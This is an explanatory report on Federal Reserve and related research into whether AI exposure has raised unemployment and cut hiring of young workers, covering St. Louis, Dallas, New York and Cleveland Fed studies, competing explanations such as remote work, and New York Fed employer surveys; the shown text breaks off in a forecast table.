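# Federal Reserve research and commentary on AI and unemployment

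## Comparing unemployment in occupations with high and low AI exposure

Since 2025, economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, have studied whether artificial intelligence is raising unemployment and making it harder for young people to find a first job. The question falls within the Fed's duties because Congress has told it to pursue maximum employment as well as stable prices. The Fed's main tool, the interest rate, works better against a general shortage of demand than against a lasting change in the kind of labor firms want.

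The Fed consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks, including those of St. Louis, Dallas, Cleveland and New York. The Board and the banks each employ economists who publish under their own names, usually with a disclaimer that the views are their own and not the Fed's. A headline about what "the Fed finds" on AI therefore tends to be based on the work of one or two people. Other Fed economists, occasionally at the same institution, may disagree with them.

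Most of these economists use the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly household survey that the Census Bureau runs for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The survey is the source of the national unemployment rate, which is the share of people working or looking for work who are jobless and looking. Interviewers visit or call each household monthly for four months, stop for eight, then resume for another four, so researchers can track who loses or finds a job from one month to the next. Interviewers record occupations and ask whether an unemployed person lost a job, quit or has just started looking. They do not ask why the employer cut the job, and no CPS table counts jobs lost to AI. The other main BLS source is the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which employers report openings, hires and separations. JOLTS breaks these down by industry but not by occupation,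 so on its own it cannot show whether vacancies for programmers have fallen faster than vacancies for cooks.

Researchers have no direct record of the cause of a worker's unemployment, so they use a score of AI exposure to compare occupations that AI could affect a great deal with those it could hardly affect. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, by Board economists Ahn and Carollo (2026), describes the most common score, which comes from Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. It uses O*NET, a federal database that lists the tasks of each occupation. For each task, a rater (GPT-4 in the version Ahn and Carollo use) judges whether access to a large language model would cut the time needed by at least half without loss of quality. A task counts in full if the language model alone would be enough, and as half a task if it would need additional software.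 The occupation's score is the average over its tasks. For example, if an occupation has ten equally important tasks, and a language model could speed up four of them that much by itself and four more with extra software, the score is (4 + 2) / 10, or 0.6.

Such a score measures what AI could technically do. Researchers have to measure AI adoption, meaning employers' actual use of AI, separately. Even heavy use does not necessarily reduce employment, since an occupation that becomes more productive can also grow. The scores have nonetheless become standard, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now has its own classification, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026).

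### The St. Louis Fed's correlation

The simplest use of these scores, and the one that drew the most headlines, was a post by two St. Louis Fed economists on August 26, 2025, *Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?* (Ozkan and Sullivan, 2025). They calculated the correlation across broad occupational groups between AI scores and the change in unemployment rates from 2022 to 2025, first using theoretical exposure as the score and then adoption. The adoption figures came from the Real-Time Population Survey, in which workers report whether they use generative AI. According to the post, 23 percent of employed people used it for work at least once a week in late 2024.

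Occupations in which AI could do more, or in which workers said they used it more, had generally seen larger increases in unemployment. A correlation runs from -1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. The correlation between AI adoption and the increase in unemployment was 0.57, according to Pringle's (2025) Fortune article, *The professions trying to get ahead with AI are those most likely*. For theoretical exposure, it was 0.47, according to AllMind's *Is AI Contributing to Rising Unemployment?*, an automated summary of the post.

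Computer and mathematical jobs stood at the top on every count. Reason's *No, These New Studies Don't Show an AI Jobs Apocalypse Is Coming* (2025) gives their exposure as roughly 80 percent, their adoption as 45 percent and the rise in their unemployment rate as 1.2 percentage points. At the bottom were personal services, with exposure of about 15 percent, adoption below 10 percent and a rise of less than 0.1 points. (Pringle's article has adoption in computer jobs at a little under 80 percent, which appears to be the exposure figure under the wrong name. The slip matters, because it turns a statement about what AI could do into one about what workers already do with it.)

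The correlation of 0.47 is imprecise because it is calculated across broad groups of occupations, not individual workers, and the standard federal classification has only 22 civilian groups at that level. The usual method converts the correlation to a scale on which its sampling error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). If there were 20 groups, the standard error would be 0.24, and the 95 percent interval, converted back to the original scale, would run from about 0.03 to 0.76. The data would then be compatible with anything from almost no relationship to a very strong one. The same calculation for the adoption correlation of 0.57 gives about 0.17 to 0.81, so the higher figure is not good evidence that adoption predicts unemployment better than exposure does.

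A sample this small is also sensitive to single cases. Computer and mathematical jobs are in the far corner of the chart, and one such point can account for much of a correlation. They are also the jobs for which 2022 is the most awkward starting year. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute told Reason that technology firms had made record profits while everyone was online during the pandemic, so a return to normal would look like a deterioration. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute objected to the adoption measure because people's reports of their internet use agree only moderately with logs of what they did. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) has since introduced two survey-based indexes that track adoption by occupation and by task, and it describes take-up at work as "widespread but shallow".

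Ozkan and Sullivan concluded that the country "may be witnessing the early stages of AI-driven job displacement", as quoted by CFO Dive, but they did not present their correlation as proof of a cause. Reason fairly called their answer tentative and noncausal. In a companion post, they found that unemployment among recent college graduates aged 23 to 27 rose from 3.25 percent in 2019 to 4.59 percent in 2025. This comparison usefully starts before the pandemic, but it is not broken down by AI exposure, so it cannot link the rise to AI.

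In February 2026, Ozkan went somewhat further in the St. Louis Fed's *Six Questions for an Economist on Employment and Generative AI* (2026). He said that the concentration of rising unemployment among recent graduates and workers in exposed occupations pointed to "fundamental labor market shifts, not merely cyclical fluctuations". He argued that the unemployment gap between people with and without degrees normally widens in a downturn, because less educated workers lose their jobs first, but that it had stayed narrow even though unemployment had been rising since mid-2023. He attributed this to the strong recovery after the pandemic and to AI's ability to do research and analysis that once required a graduate. He also acknowledged that the weakness in computer and technology jobs may partly be a return toward the historical average after extraordinary demand for digital services during the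 pandemic. Others writing for the St. Louis Fed in 2026 attributed young adults' difficulties to the business cycle.

Other studies comparing unemployment by AI exposure disagree even on the direction of the relationship. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025), a research organization in Washington, used the same public CPS data and found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. A Brookings review describes this result as generally robust to the choice of exposure score. Highly exposed workers were also the least likely to leave the labor force, which suggests they were not giving up on finding work. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combined theoretical exposure with records of actual use and reported no systematic increase in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022.

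Researchers disagree partly because they define high exposure differently. Ahn and Carollo divided workers by the share of their tasks that AI could speed up, and put only those above 75 percent in the top group. That group includes software developers, bookkeepers and data entry clerks, and makes up just 4 percent of the labor force. Its unemployment rate rose by 1.4 percentage points after language models arrived at the end of 2022, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 points in the other groups. Sorting workers into equal fifths or thirds combines this group with a much larger number of moderately exposed workers, which shrinks the difference. Because the group is so small, its 1.4-point increase adds less than 0.06 points to the national rate.

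### The Dallas Fed's check on young workers

If AI mainly affects people at the start of their careers, averages over all ages will hide the effect. The first evidence of such an effect came from payroll records. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. They used data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US employees, though their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month.

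The figure has since grown, partly because Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen changed how they calculate it. The August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that exposed occupations employ 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if their employment of young workers had grown as fast as it did in less exposed occupations. By the new measure, the shortfall in July 2025 was 15 percent, so the like-for-like increase is four points rather than six. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The paper calls these results descriptive, not causal. An earlier note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), acknowledges that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 after controlling for what happened to each firm as a whole, and that something other than AI probably accounts for at least part of the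 earlier fall.

ADP's customers are not a random sample of American employers. In January 2026 two researchers at the Dallas Fed therefore looked for the same pattern in the CPS. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, ranked occupations by the Eloundou score and cut the ranking so that each category held a third of employment in 2024:

- The least exposed third includes cashiers, janitors and people who move freight and stock.
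- The middle third includes truck drivers, retail salespersons and schoolteachers.
- The most exposed third includes supervisors of retail staff, secretaries and customer service representatives.

They then separated young workers, aged 20 to 24, from those aged 25 to 55, which gave six groups. The CPS follows about 100,000 people, and a sixth of that is a small sample for monthly figures, so they averaged over twelve months.

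The share of employment held steady or grew for five of the six groups. For young workers in the most exposed occupations, it fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Atkinson and Yamco do not state the denominator, but it must be total employment among young workers, because people aged 20 to 24 are only about 9 percent of the labor force and so could not hold 16 percent of all jobs.

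The 0.9-point drop in the Dallas share and the Stanford figure of 13 percent are in different units. Relative to its starting level, the Dallas share fell by between 5 and 6 percent, which is smaller than the payroll result but in the same direction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who produced the Stanford figure, found the same discrepancy when they turned to national surveys. Their CPS results were mostly noise. In the larger American Community Survey, employment of young workers between 2022 and 2024 grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, with a margin of error that includes zero. The gap in the ADP payroll data over a comparable period was 13.2 points. The researchers advise against applying the size of the payroll effect to the whole economy. On present evidence, the direction of the change for young workers is better established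 than its size.

To estimate the effect on the national unemployment rate, Atkinson and Yamco assumed the worst case for AI, in which every young person missing from the exposed occupations is now unemployed. Nine percent of the labor force times 0.9 points is 0.08, or about 0.1 points on the national rate. The true effect would be smaller because some of them will have taken other work or stayed in education. But the calculation leaves out everyone over 24. Ahn and Carollo, who cover all ages and use data to mid-2026, estimate that the natural rate of unemployment, the level that remains when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump, has risen by about 0.2 points since language models appeared, "albeit with considerable uncertainty". The actual unemployment rate rose by 0.7 points between November 2022 and May 2026, so by either estimate most of the rise had other causes.

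Atkinson and Yamco also examined whether employment declined because more people left these occupations or because fewer entered them. They found no increase in young, highly exposed workers moving from a job into unemployment, which is evidence against layoffs as the cause. The job-finding rate of the unemployed did not set this group apart either, since it had fallen in all six groups. The difference appeared among people entering the labor force, typically from education. Some of them find work in their first month, and the rest start out unemployed. For young people entering jobs with low exposure, the chance of finding work immediately has held steady since November 2022. For the young, most exposed group, it has dropped by more than 3 points since a peak in November 2023, and Atkinson and Yamco saw no similar pattern in past business cycles. Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues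 also attribute the gap to reduced hiring, and they found that separations fell at least as much in exposed jobs as elsewhere.

### The last-occupation problem

Atkinson and Yamco measured employment instead of unemployment rates by occupation because the CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job. Someone who wants to be a programmer but has never been one is therefore not counted as an unemployed programmer. This limitation affects every study that uses such rates, including the St. Louis one.

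Their example is a computer science graduate whom no one hires as a programmer because of AI. If the graduate waited tables during college, the CPS counts them as an unemployed waiter. Unemployment then rises in food service, a low-exposure occupation, and does not change among programmers. So if AI harmed workers only by keeping beginners from being hired, a comparison of unemployment rates could show no effect, or one with the wrong sign. This makes the results from EIG and Anthropic somewhat less reassuring. It also means that the 1.2-point rise in unemployment that Ozkan and Sullivan found in computer and mathematical jobs comes from people who already had such a job and are now without one.

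This can be consistent with the Dallas finding that layoffs have not increased, because unemployment also rises when the usual number of people lose their jobs but take longer to find new ones. If a fraction s of workers lose their jobs each month and a fraction f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at about s / (s + f). In Ahn and Carollo's most exposed group, s has averaged 0.8 percent and f 24.4 percent since 2012, which gives an unemployment rate of 3.2 percent. If s stayed the same and f fell to 18 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the rate would rise to 4.3 percent.

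Two Fed studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that something like this has happened. Ahn and Carollo found that the job-finding rate of the most exposed workers had fallen persistently and by more than that of other groups, while their rate of job loss had risen only slightly. In November, the Cleveland Fed's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026) reported that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because of slower job finding rather than faster separations. By contrast, the Dallas study had found that unemployed people's chances of finding work declined about equally across the groups. The newer studies use more recent data, and Ahn and Carollo classify the unemployed by their old jobs, which Atkinson and Yamco declined to do.

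About 10 percent of the unemployed in the CPS have no exposure score because their recorded occupation is either missing or military. Ahn and Carollo filled in what they could from the same person's other interviews, which left about 5 percent without a score, nearly all of them new entrants. This group accounts for about 0.2 points of the 0.7-point rise in national unemployment up to May 2026. To include them, Ahn and Carollo gave each person the average score of people with the same education and demographic traits who had worked in only one month of the survey. This increases the rise in unemployment in the least exposed group from 0.4 to 0.9 points, much closer to the top group's 1.4 points but still below it. Ahn and Carollo regard their conclusions as robust either way. However, the CPS has no data that would allow a better estimate for people who have never held a job, so a would-be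 programmer is given the average score of people who have barely worked.

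## Separating AI from other causes of weak hiring

Young people's job prospects worsened as AI spread, but other things changed at the same time. The Fed began raising interest rates in March 2022, firms cut back on hiring, and remote work became about four times as common as before the pandemic. Several of these changes affected the same occupations as AI. Software developers, for example, have high AI exposure scores, can work from home, and may well work in an industry that overhired in 2021. Researchers who compare occupations by exposure score alone could therefore attribute the effects of these other changes to AI.

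### When the gap opened

One way to separate the causes is to check the dates. For the New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (May 2026), Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa used job advertisements that the company Lightcast collected from employers' websites and job boards. Their exposure score, which came from Anthropic, is stricter than the Eloundou score. A task scores highly only if AI could do most of it, people already use AI for it, and they mostly use AI to automate the task rather than to help with it. By this measure, 40 percent of workers are in occupations with no exposure, and fewer than 10 percent are in occupations that score 0.4 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Audoly and his coauthors set the cutoff for high exposure at 0.2 and got similar results with other cutoffs.

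For each quarter from 2018 to 2025, the researchers estimated how job postings in occupations highly exposed to AI had changed relative to those in other occupations, using the last quarter before ChatGPT's release as the baseline. This controls for permanent differences between occupations and economy-wide swings in hiring. If AI had substantially reduced demand for workers in the exposed occupations, postings for the two groups should have moved together until late 2022, then diverged and stayed apart, with the gap probably growing as more firms adopted the technology.

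Job postings for occupations exposed to AI were already falling relative to those for other occupations before ChatGPT's release. There was no clear break in the trend afterwards, and the gap stopped widening after 2023. Within the exposed occupations, postings for junior jobs did not fall relative to those for senior jobs. Audoly and colleagues concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is not its main cause.

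The early start of the decline is good evidence that something other than AI began it. The flattening after 2023 is weaker evidence, because postings measure recruitment, and employment can keep falling after recruitment settles at a lower level. An occupation with 1,000 young workers, 30 percent of whom leave each year, needs 300 new ones a year to stay the same size. If hiring drops to 240 a year and stays there, employment falls to 940 after one year, 898 after two and eventually 800. A stable gap in postings is thus compatible with the employment gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found still widening in June 2026.

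Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring, because an employer can fill several positions from one advertisement, leave an advertisement up without hiring anyone, or give a job labeled junior to someone with ten years' experience. Records of actual hires point more strongly to AI as a cause. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that uses administrative records linking workers to employers, finds that hires of 22- to 24-year-olds fell immediately and persistently after ChatGPT's release in the most exposed combinations of industry and state. Employment of early-career workers in the most exposed fifth fell by 12 percent over ten quarters, after statistical adjustment. However, the paper measures exposure by industry, which makes it harder to separate the effect of AI from a slump in particular industries than it would be in a study of occupations.

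The payroll data also show a decline that began before ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed from 2018–19 to mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022 it was roughly back to its 2018–19 level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore argue that the end of a pandemic boom can account for the first 13 points of the fall but not the remaining 17. Those 17 points are not necessarily due to AI, since remote work and disrupted schooling also outlasted the boom.

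To address the technology slump more directly, Board economists Crane and Soto (2026), in *AI and Coder Employment*, calculated how employment in programming-intensive occupations would have changed if coders had remained a constant share of each industry's workforce. For example, if 40 percent of coders worked in an industry that shrank by 5 percent and the rest in industries that grew by 2 percent, their expected employment would change by (0.4 × −5) + (0.6 × 2), or −0.8 percent. A larger fall would point to something specific to coders. After this adjustment, coder employment has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT's release than before, although it is still growing. The adjustment accounts for shrinking industries but not for changes that affected coders in all industries at once, which could include remote work.

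### The St. Louis Fed's five factors

William Rodgers of the St. Louis Fed and Alice Kassens of Roanoke College tried to measure several causes together. Their general view, published in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (June 22, 2026), is that the United States has a low-hire, low-fire labor market, in which firms lay off few people and hire few. People who already have jobs are fairly safe, but young people suffer first because they depend on new vacancies to get in. Four months earlier, Ozkan, at the same bank, had given more weight to lasting structural change.

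The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) breaks down the deterioration in young workers' job outcomes since April 2023, when the labor market was at its tightest. By December 2025, the unemployment rate of 18- to 24-year-olds had risen by 3.51 percentage points, and their employment-to-population ratio, the share of the age group with a job, had fallen by 2.24 points. Among people aged 25 to 64, unemployment had risen by only 0.63 points and the employment ratio had risen slightly.

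Rodgers and Kassens related individual outcomes in the CPS to workers' characteristics and five factors: job openings (from JOLTS), AI-related job openings, manufacturing employment, the foreign-born population and women's federal employment. Their measures of labor demand vary by state and month. They then predicted how much the change in each factor since April 2023 would have affected young people's outcomes. Falling job openings made the largest contribution. AI-related openings accounted for about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds and 45 percent of the fall in their employment ratio.

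The AI factor counts Lightcast postings that ask for skills such as machine learning or generative AI, so its one-third share of the rise does not show that AI took those jobs. If a firm stopped hiring junior copywriters because a chatbot did their work, the count would not change. Rodgers and Kassens state that the measure does not capture whether firms use AI to automate jobs. They suggest instead that demand for AI skills raises the bar for beginners, which is plausible but is a different mechanism from replacement. Because the measure does not capture automation, the data also cannot support their further statement that AI is not eliminating jobs across the economy. If AI has led some employers to open fewer positions, that effect is part of the job-openings factor, which they treat as the business cycle.

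The figures for recent graduates show how cautiously readers should treat the shares. The table gives each factor's predicted contribution, in percentage points, from April 2023 to December 2025.

| Factor | Unemployment rate | Employment-to-population ratio | Labor force participation rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Job openings | +2.20 | −2.64 | −0.82 |
| AI-related job openings | +1.68 | −0.79 | +0.70 |
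| Manufacturing contraction | −1.60 | +2.22 | +0.97 |
| Foreign-born population | −0.11 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| Women's federal employment | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Sum of the five | +2.18 | −1.06 | +0.93 |
| Actual change | +1.98 | −3.23 | −1.58 |

For unemployment, the five terms sum to 2.18 points, close to the actual rise of 1.98. But the fit depends on the manufacturing term of −1.60. Without it, the other four would predict a rise of 3.78 points, nearly twice what happened. Rodgers and Kassens say that the factors other than job openings and AI often explained little or none of the deterioration. This is true of the foreign-born population and women's federal employment, whose terms are tiny. It is true of manufacturing only because its term is negative. That term is almost the same size as the AI term, and it is hard to see why shrinking factories would have cut graduates' unemployment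 by 1.6 points. The manufacturing term may reflect something else that changed over the same months, in which case the AI term could too.

The fit is much worse for employment, where the terms sum to −1.06 points against an actual −3.23, leaving about two-thirds of the fall unexplained. The employment ratio depends on how many graduates are in the labor force as well as how many of those find work, and the participation column shows a predicted rise of 0.93 points against an actual fall of 1.58. The model therefore comes close on unemployment but does not account for the graduates who left the labor force.

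Percentage shares can also mislead because the factors' predicted effects offset each other. The predicted effect of AI-related openings equals 85 percent of the actual rise in graduates' unemployment, compared with 111 percent for job openings and −81 percent for manufacturing. The post gives no margins of error for these figures. Among Black new entrants with no more than a high school diploma, unemployment rose by 12.75 percentage points, while the five factors together predict a rise of about 4 points.

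Payroll records allow a separate check on the business-cycle explanation. If higher interest rates caused the weakness in exposed occupations, the gap should shrink after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it stayed at about 18 points for workers aged 22 to 25. Highly exposed occupations tend to be less sensitive to rates, because construction and similar work is very sensitive but barely exposed to AI. The sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. A general hiring freeze could also hurt exposed occupations more, because their workers tend to start later, after college, but the gap also appears in occupations that employ few graduates.

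### Remote work as a rival cause

The most specific explanation other than AI came from the New York Fed on June 1, 2026. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel (2026), with Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia and Amanda Pallais of Harvard, attributed 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work. They propose that beginners learn from the people sitting near them, so a firm whose staff are scattered has less reason to hire someone who needs a lot of training.

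Emanuel and her coauthors used the CPS to compare occupations whose tasks people can easily do from home, such as software engineering, with those that need physical presence, such as mechanical engineering. In the remotable occupations, unemployment among young graduates rose by almost 1 percentage point between 2017–19 and 2022–24, while it fell slightly among older workers. In the other occupations, young graduates' unemployment rose relative to that of older workers in 2020 but soon returned to its earlier level. Since many young graduates are in remotable occupations, this difference accounts for 64 percent of their overall increase, in what the economists call a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The estimate also relies on unemployment rates by occupation, which provide little information about graduates who have never had a job in their field.

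Jobs that can be done remotely also tend to be exposed to AI, so the economists repeated the comparison while holding AI exposure constant. The differences between younger and older workers persisted. They also note that unemployment among young graduates began to rise before AI was widely used. Harrington told LAist that AI exposure did not explain the divergence in 2022–24 but that this could change. Much of the widening in the payroll data came after that period.

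The evidence for the training mechanism comes from software engineers at one Fortune 500 company. *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026) compares two kinds of team, those in one office and those already spread over several sites, before and after the company closed its offices in 2020 and again when it called staff back. Sitting near teammates increased the feedback engineers received on their code by 18.3 percent, with the largest gains for younger and newer staff. However, it also led experienced engineers to write less code. The company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed. After they reopened, it hired more of them again, except on teams that remained spread out.

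This evidence is careful, but it comes from one firm. A reader objected under the New York Fed post that software engineers have code review and easily measured output, so the result may not apply to finance, consulting or health care. The national comparison covers many more occupations but does not measure training. Another reader suggested that experienced workers want remote jobs and crowd out beginners. The reply was that the share of the labor force in occupations that can be done remotely has hardly changed.

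Independent researchers have found the same pattern in a much larger dataset. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. An occupation's rank by AI exposure has a correlation of 0.77 with its rank by suitability for remote work. When each measure is used alone, an increase of two standard deviations predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler included both measures, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until they could not distinguish it from zero.

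Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payroll data and reached a different conclusion. When they controlled for remote work with the same measure, their 18-point gap for young workers fell only to 15 points. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists, which remote work does not readily explain. When they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a smaller junior share of hires. The disagreement, which neither team has settled, may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online résumés, or from how each team defined a junior worker.

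The effects of AI and remote work may not be fully separable. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work broke junior office jobs into digital tasks that AI could take over. If so, part of the decline required both, and there is no correct way to divide that part between them.

A reader who puts the New York and St. Louis estimates side by side might add 64 percent to one-third and conclude that remote work and AI together explain nearly everything. The sum has no meaning, because the percentages are shares of different increases:

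| | Emanuel | St. Louis Fed |
|---|---|---|
| Group | College graduates aged 18 to 28 | Everyone aged 18 to 24 |
| Period | 2017–19 average to 2022–24 average | April 2023 to December 2025 |
| Rise in unemployment | About 0.6 points | 3.51 points |
| Method | Comparison of remotable and other occupations | Predictions from five factors, without remote work |

The St. Louis period begins in the middle of the New York study's final years, so only the New York study includes any increase before April 2023. Using the St. Louis figure for recent graduates would make the groups more alike, but it would put the AI share at 85 percent and the total at 149 percent.

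### The longer decline in graduates' advantage

The Cleveland Fed's *Are Young College Graduates Losing Their Edge in the Job Market?* (November 2025), by Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak, covers a much longer period, using CPS data on people aged 22 to 27 going back to 1976. Between 1976 and 2000, 47.0 percent of unemployed graduates left unemployment each month, against 41.2 percent of those with only a high school education. In the year to June 2025, the rates were 37.1 percent for graduates and 41.5 percent for the high school group. The rates at which the two groups became unemployed had hardly changed.

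Cline and Kaymak separated people who left unemployment by finding a job from those who gave up the search. The change came from job finding, where graduates' advantage had been shrinking since about 2000 and was gone by about 2019. They suggest that the number of graduates kept growing after employers' demand stopped shifting toward degrees. AI cannot explain a decline that began two decades before ChatGPT. Graduates still earn more and lose their jobs less often.

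A long decline makes a recent effect of AI harder to measure but does not rule it out, and Kaymak himself reported a year later that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a comparison by exposure will partly reflect whatever was already happening to graduates. Atkinson named education as a possible explanation for the Dallas result. In the payroll data, the gap for young workers halves, from 18 points to 9, once Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of graduates in each occupation. They regard the two figures as the ends of a range. The lower figure is better if educated workers suffered a separate shock, and the higher one is better if AI harms workers by replacing what they learned in college.

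Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reviewed this literature, along with AI's effects on investment, prices and productivity, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, dated November 12, 2026. They judge the labor market effects so far to be "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, before the latest Board and Cleveland Fed studies of job finding appeared.

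## Asking employers: the New York Fed's surveys

The studies described so far infer AI's role by comparing occupations. Asking employers what they did because of AI is more direct. The BLS does not do this, and its employer surveys do not record why employment changed, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) explains. The BLS plans to add AI questions to its time-use survey from January 2027, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026), but it will ask individuals which tasks they use AI for.

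The New York Fed began asking businesses about AI's effects on employment in 2024, and it asks about layoffs, hiring and retraining separately. The Census Bureau has asked since 2025 whether AI is increasing or decreasing businesses' overall employment.

### The firms and the questions

The New York Fed runs two monthly business surveys, one of manufacturers in New York State and one of service firms in New York State, northern New Jersey and Fairfield County, Connecticut. It sends them to more than 300 executives and managers, and about two-thirds of the firms have 100 or fewer employees, according to the New York Fed's *Tracking the Economy in Real‑Time Through Regional Business Surveys* (2025). A service firm's respondent is usually its president or chief executive. The bank sends its survey to the same pool of service firms each month, and their mix of industries is close to the region's,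 according to FRED's *Business Leaders Survey*, a description on the St. Louis Fed's data site.

Four or five times a year, the New York Fed adds special questions on a current issue to its business surveys and lists them in *Regional Business Surveys*. It has asked about AI every August since 2024 and published the answers in early September in *AI and the Labor Market* (2024), *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026).

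The New York Fed changed its definition of AI use after the first year. In 2024 the bank asked whether firms had used AI in the past six months to help produce goods or services, with examples including chatbots, machine learning, data analytics and speech recognition. In 2025 it asked about firms' use of AI "as part of their business process", with examples such as marketing, data management and customer service. That year and in 2026, it did not count firms that used AI only to search for information. Some of the increase between 2024 and 2025 may therefore come from the change in wording, although the bank's economists treat the three years as one series.

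A firm can count as a user without using AI much. In the median service firm that had adopted AI by August 2026, 17 percent of workers used it, and in the median manufacturer 7 percent did. Three-quarters of service firms described their AI investment as minimal to modest, a range that includes free tools at the low end.

| Percent | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Service firms using AI** | 25 | 40 | 61 |
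| *Of those using AI:* | | | |
| Laid off workers because of AI | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Hired fewer workers because of AI | not asked | 12 | 15 |
| Hired more workers because of AI | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Retrained workers because of AI | 24 | 35 | just over a third |
| **Manufacturers using AI** | 16 | 26 | 51 |
| *Of those using AI:* | | | |
| Laid off workers because of AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hired fewer workers because of AI | not asked | 0 | a handful of firms |
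| Hired more workers because of AI | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Retrained workers because of AI | 31 | 14 | more than 20 |

In all three years retraining was the most common response, and the economists conclude that AI is much more likely to lead a firm to retrain its workers than to replace them. Most of this retraining helps people do their current jobs with AI. But it ranges from formal workshops to show-and-tell sessions among colleagues, so a firm could answer yes whether it spent an afternoon on chatbots or retrained a whole department.

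### Shares of AI users and shares of all firms

The percentages for layoffs, hiring and retraining are shares of the firms that use AI. The text of the 2026 post gives the layoff figure as 4 percent "of service firms", but the chart has the correct label. The distinction matters because the number of firms using AI has grown so fast. The share of all service firms that took a step because of AI is the published figure multiplied by the share of firms using AI. In 2025, 12 percent of the 40 percent using AI had hired fewer people, which is 4.8 percent of all service firms. In 2026, it was 15 percent of 61 percent, or 9.2 percent.

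| Percent of all service firms | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Laid off workers because of AI | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Hired fewer workers because of AI | not asked | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| Hired more workers because of AI | 1.3 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| Retrained workers because of AI | 6 | 14 | about 21 |

The published figure for hiring fewer people barely moved between 2025 and 2026, and the post describes the two years as similar. Yet the share of all service firms hiring fewer people almost doubled, as did the share hiring more. The published figure for layoffs fell from 10 percent in 2024 to 4 percent in 2026, but the share of all firms making layoffs was practically the same in both years.

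Some of these percentages are based on very few firms. In August 2026, the New York Fed's *Business Leaders Survey* (2026) had 206 replies from service firms, and its *Empire State Manufacturing Survey* (2026) had 97 from manufacturers. If all 206 service firms answered the AI questions, about 126 of them used AI, and the 4 percent of those that reported layoffs were five firms. The December 2025 *Business Leaders Survey* (2025) had 190 replies. If the samples in August 2024 and August 2025 were that size, the earlier layoff figures of 10 percent and 1 percent would have come from about five firms and one firm, so the three figures don't establish a trend.

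The share of all firms that hired fewer people rose by 4.4 points, from about nine firms to about 19, which is more substantial but still uncertain. For two independent random samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5 points either way. The comparison is probably somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests, because the bank surveys many of the same firms each year. Only the growth in AI use, at 21 points in one year, is far too large to be due to chance.

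### How firms' forecasts turned out

In 2024 and 2025 the bank also asked firms about their plans for the next six months. *You're much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI* (Ma, 2025), in Fortune, reports some of the exact figures for 2025 from the bank's charts. The table compares service firms' expectations with what they reported a year later. The first row shows shares of all service firms. In the other rows, the expectations are shares of firms planning to use AI, and the reports are shares of firms using it.

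| Percent | Expected, August 2024 | Reported, August 2025 | Expected, August 2025 | Reported, August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Use AI | 32 | 40 | 44 | 61 |
| Lay off workers | 12 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
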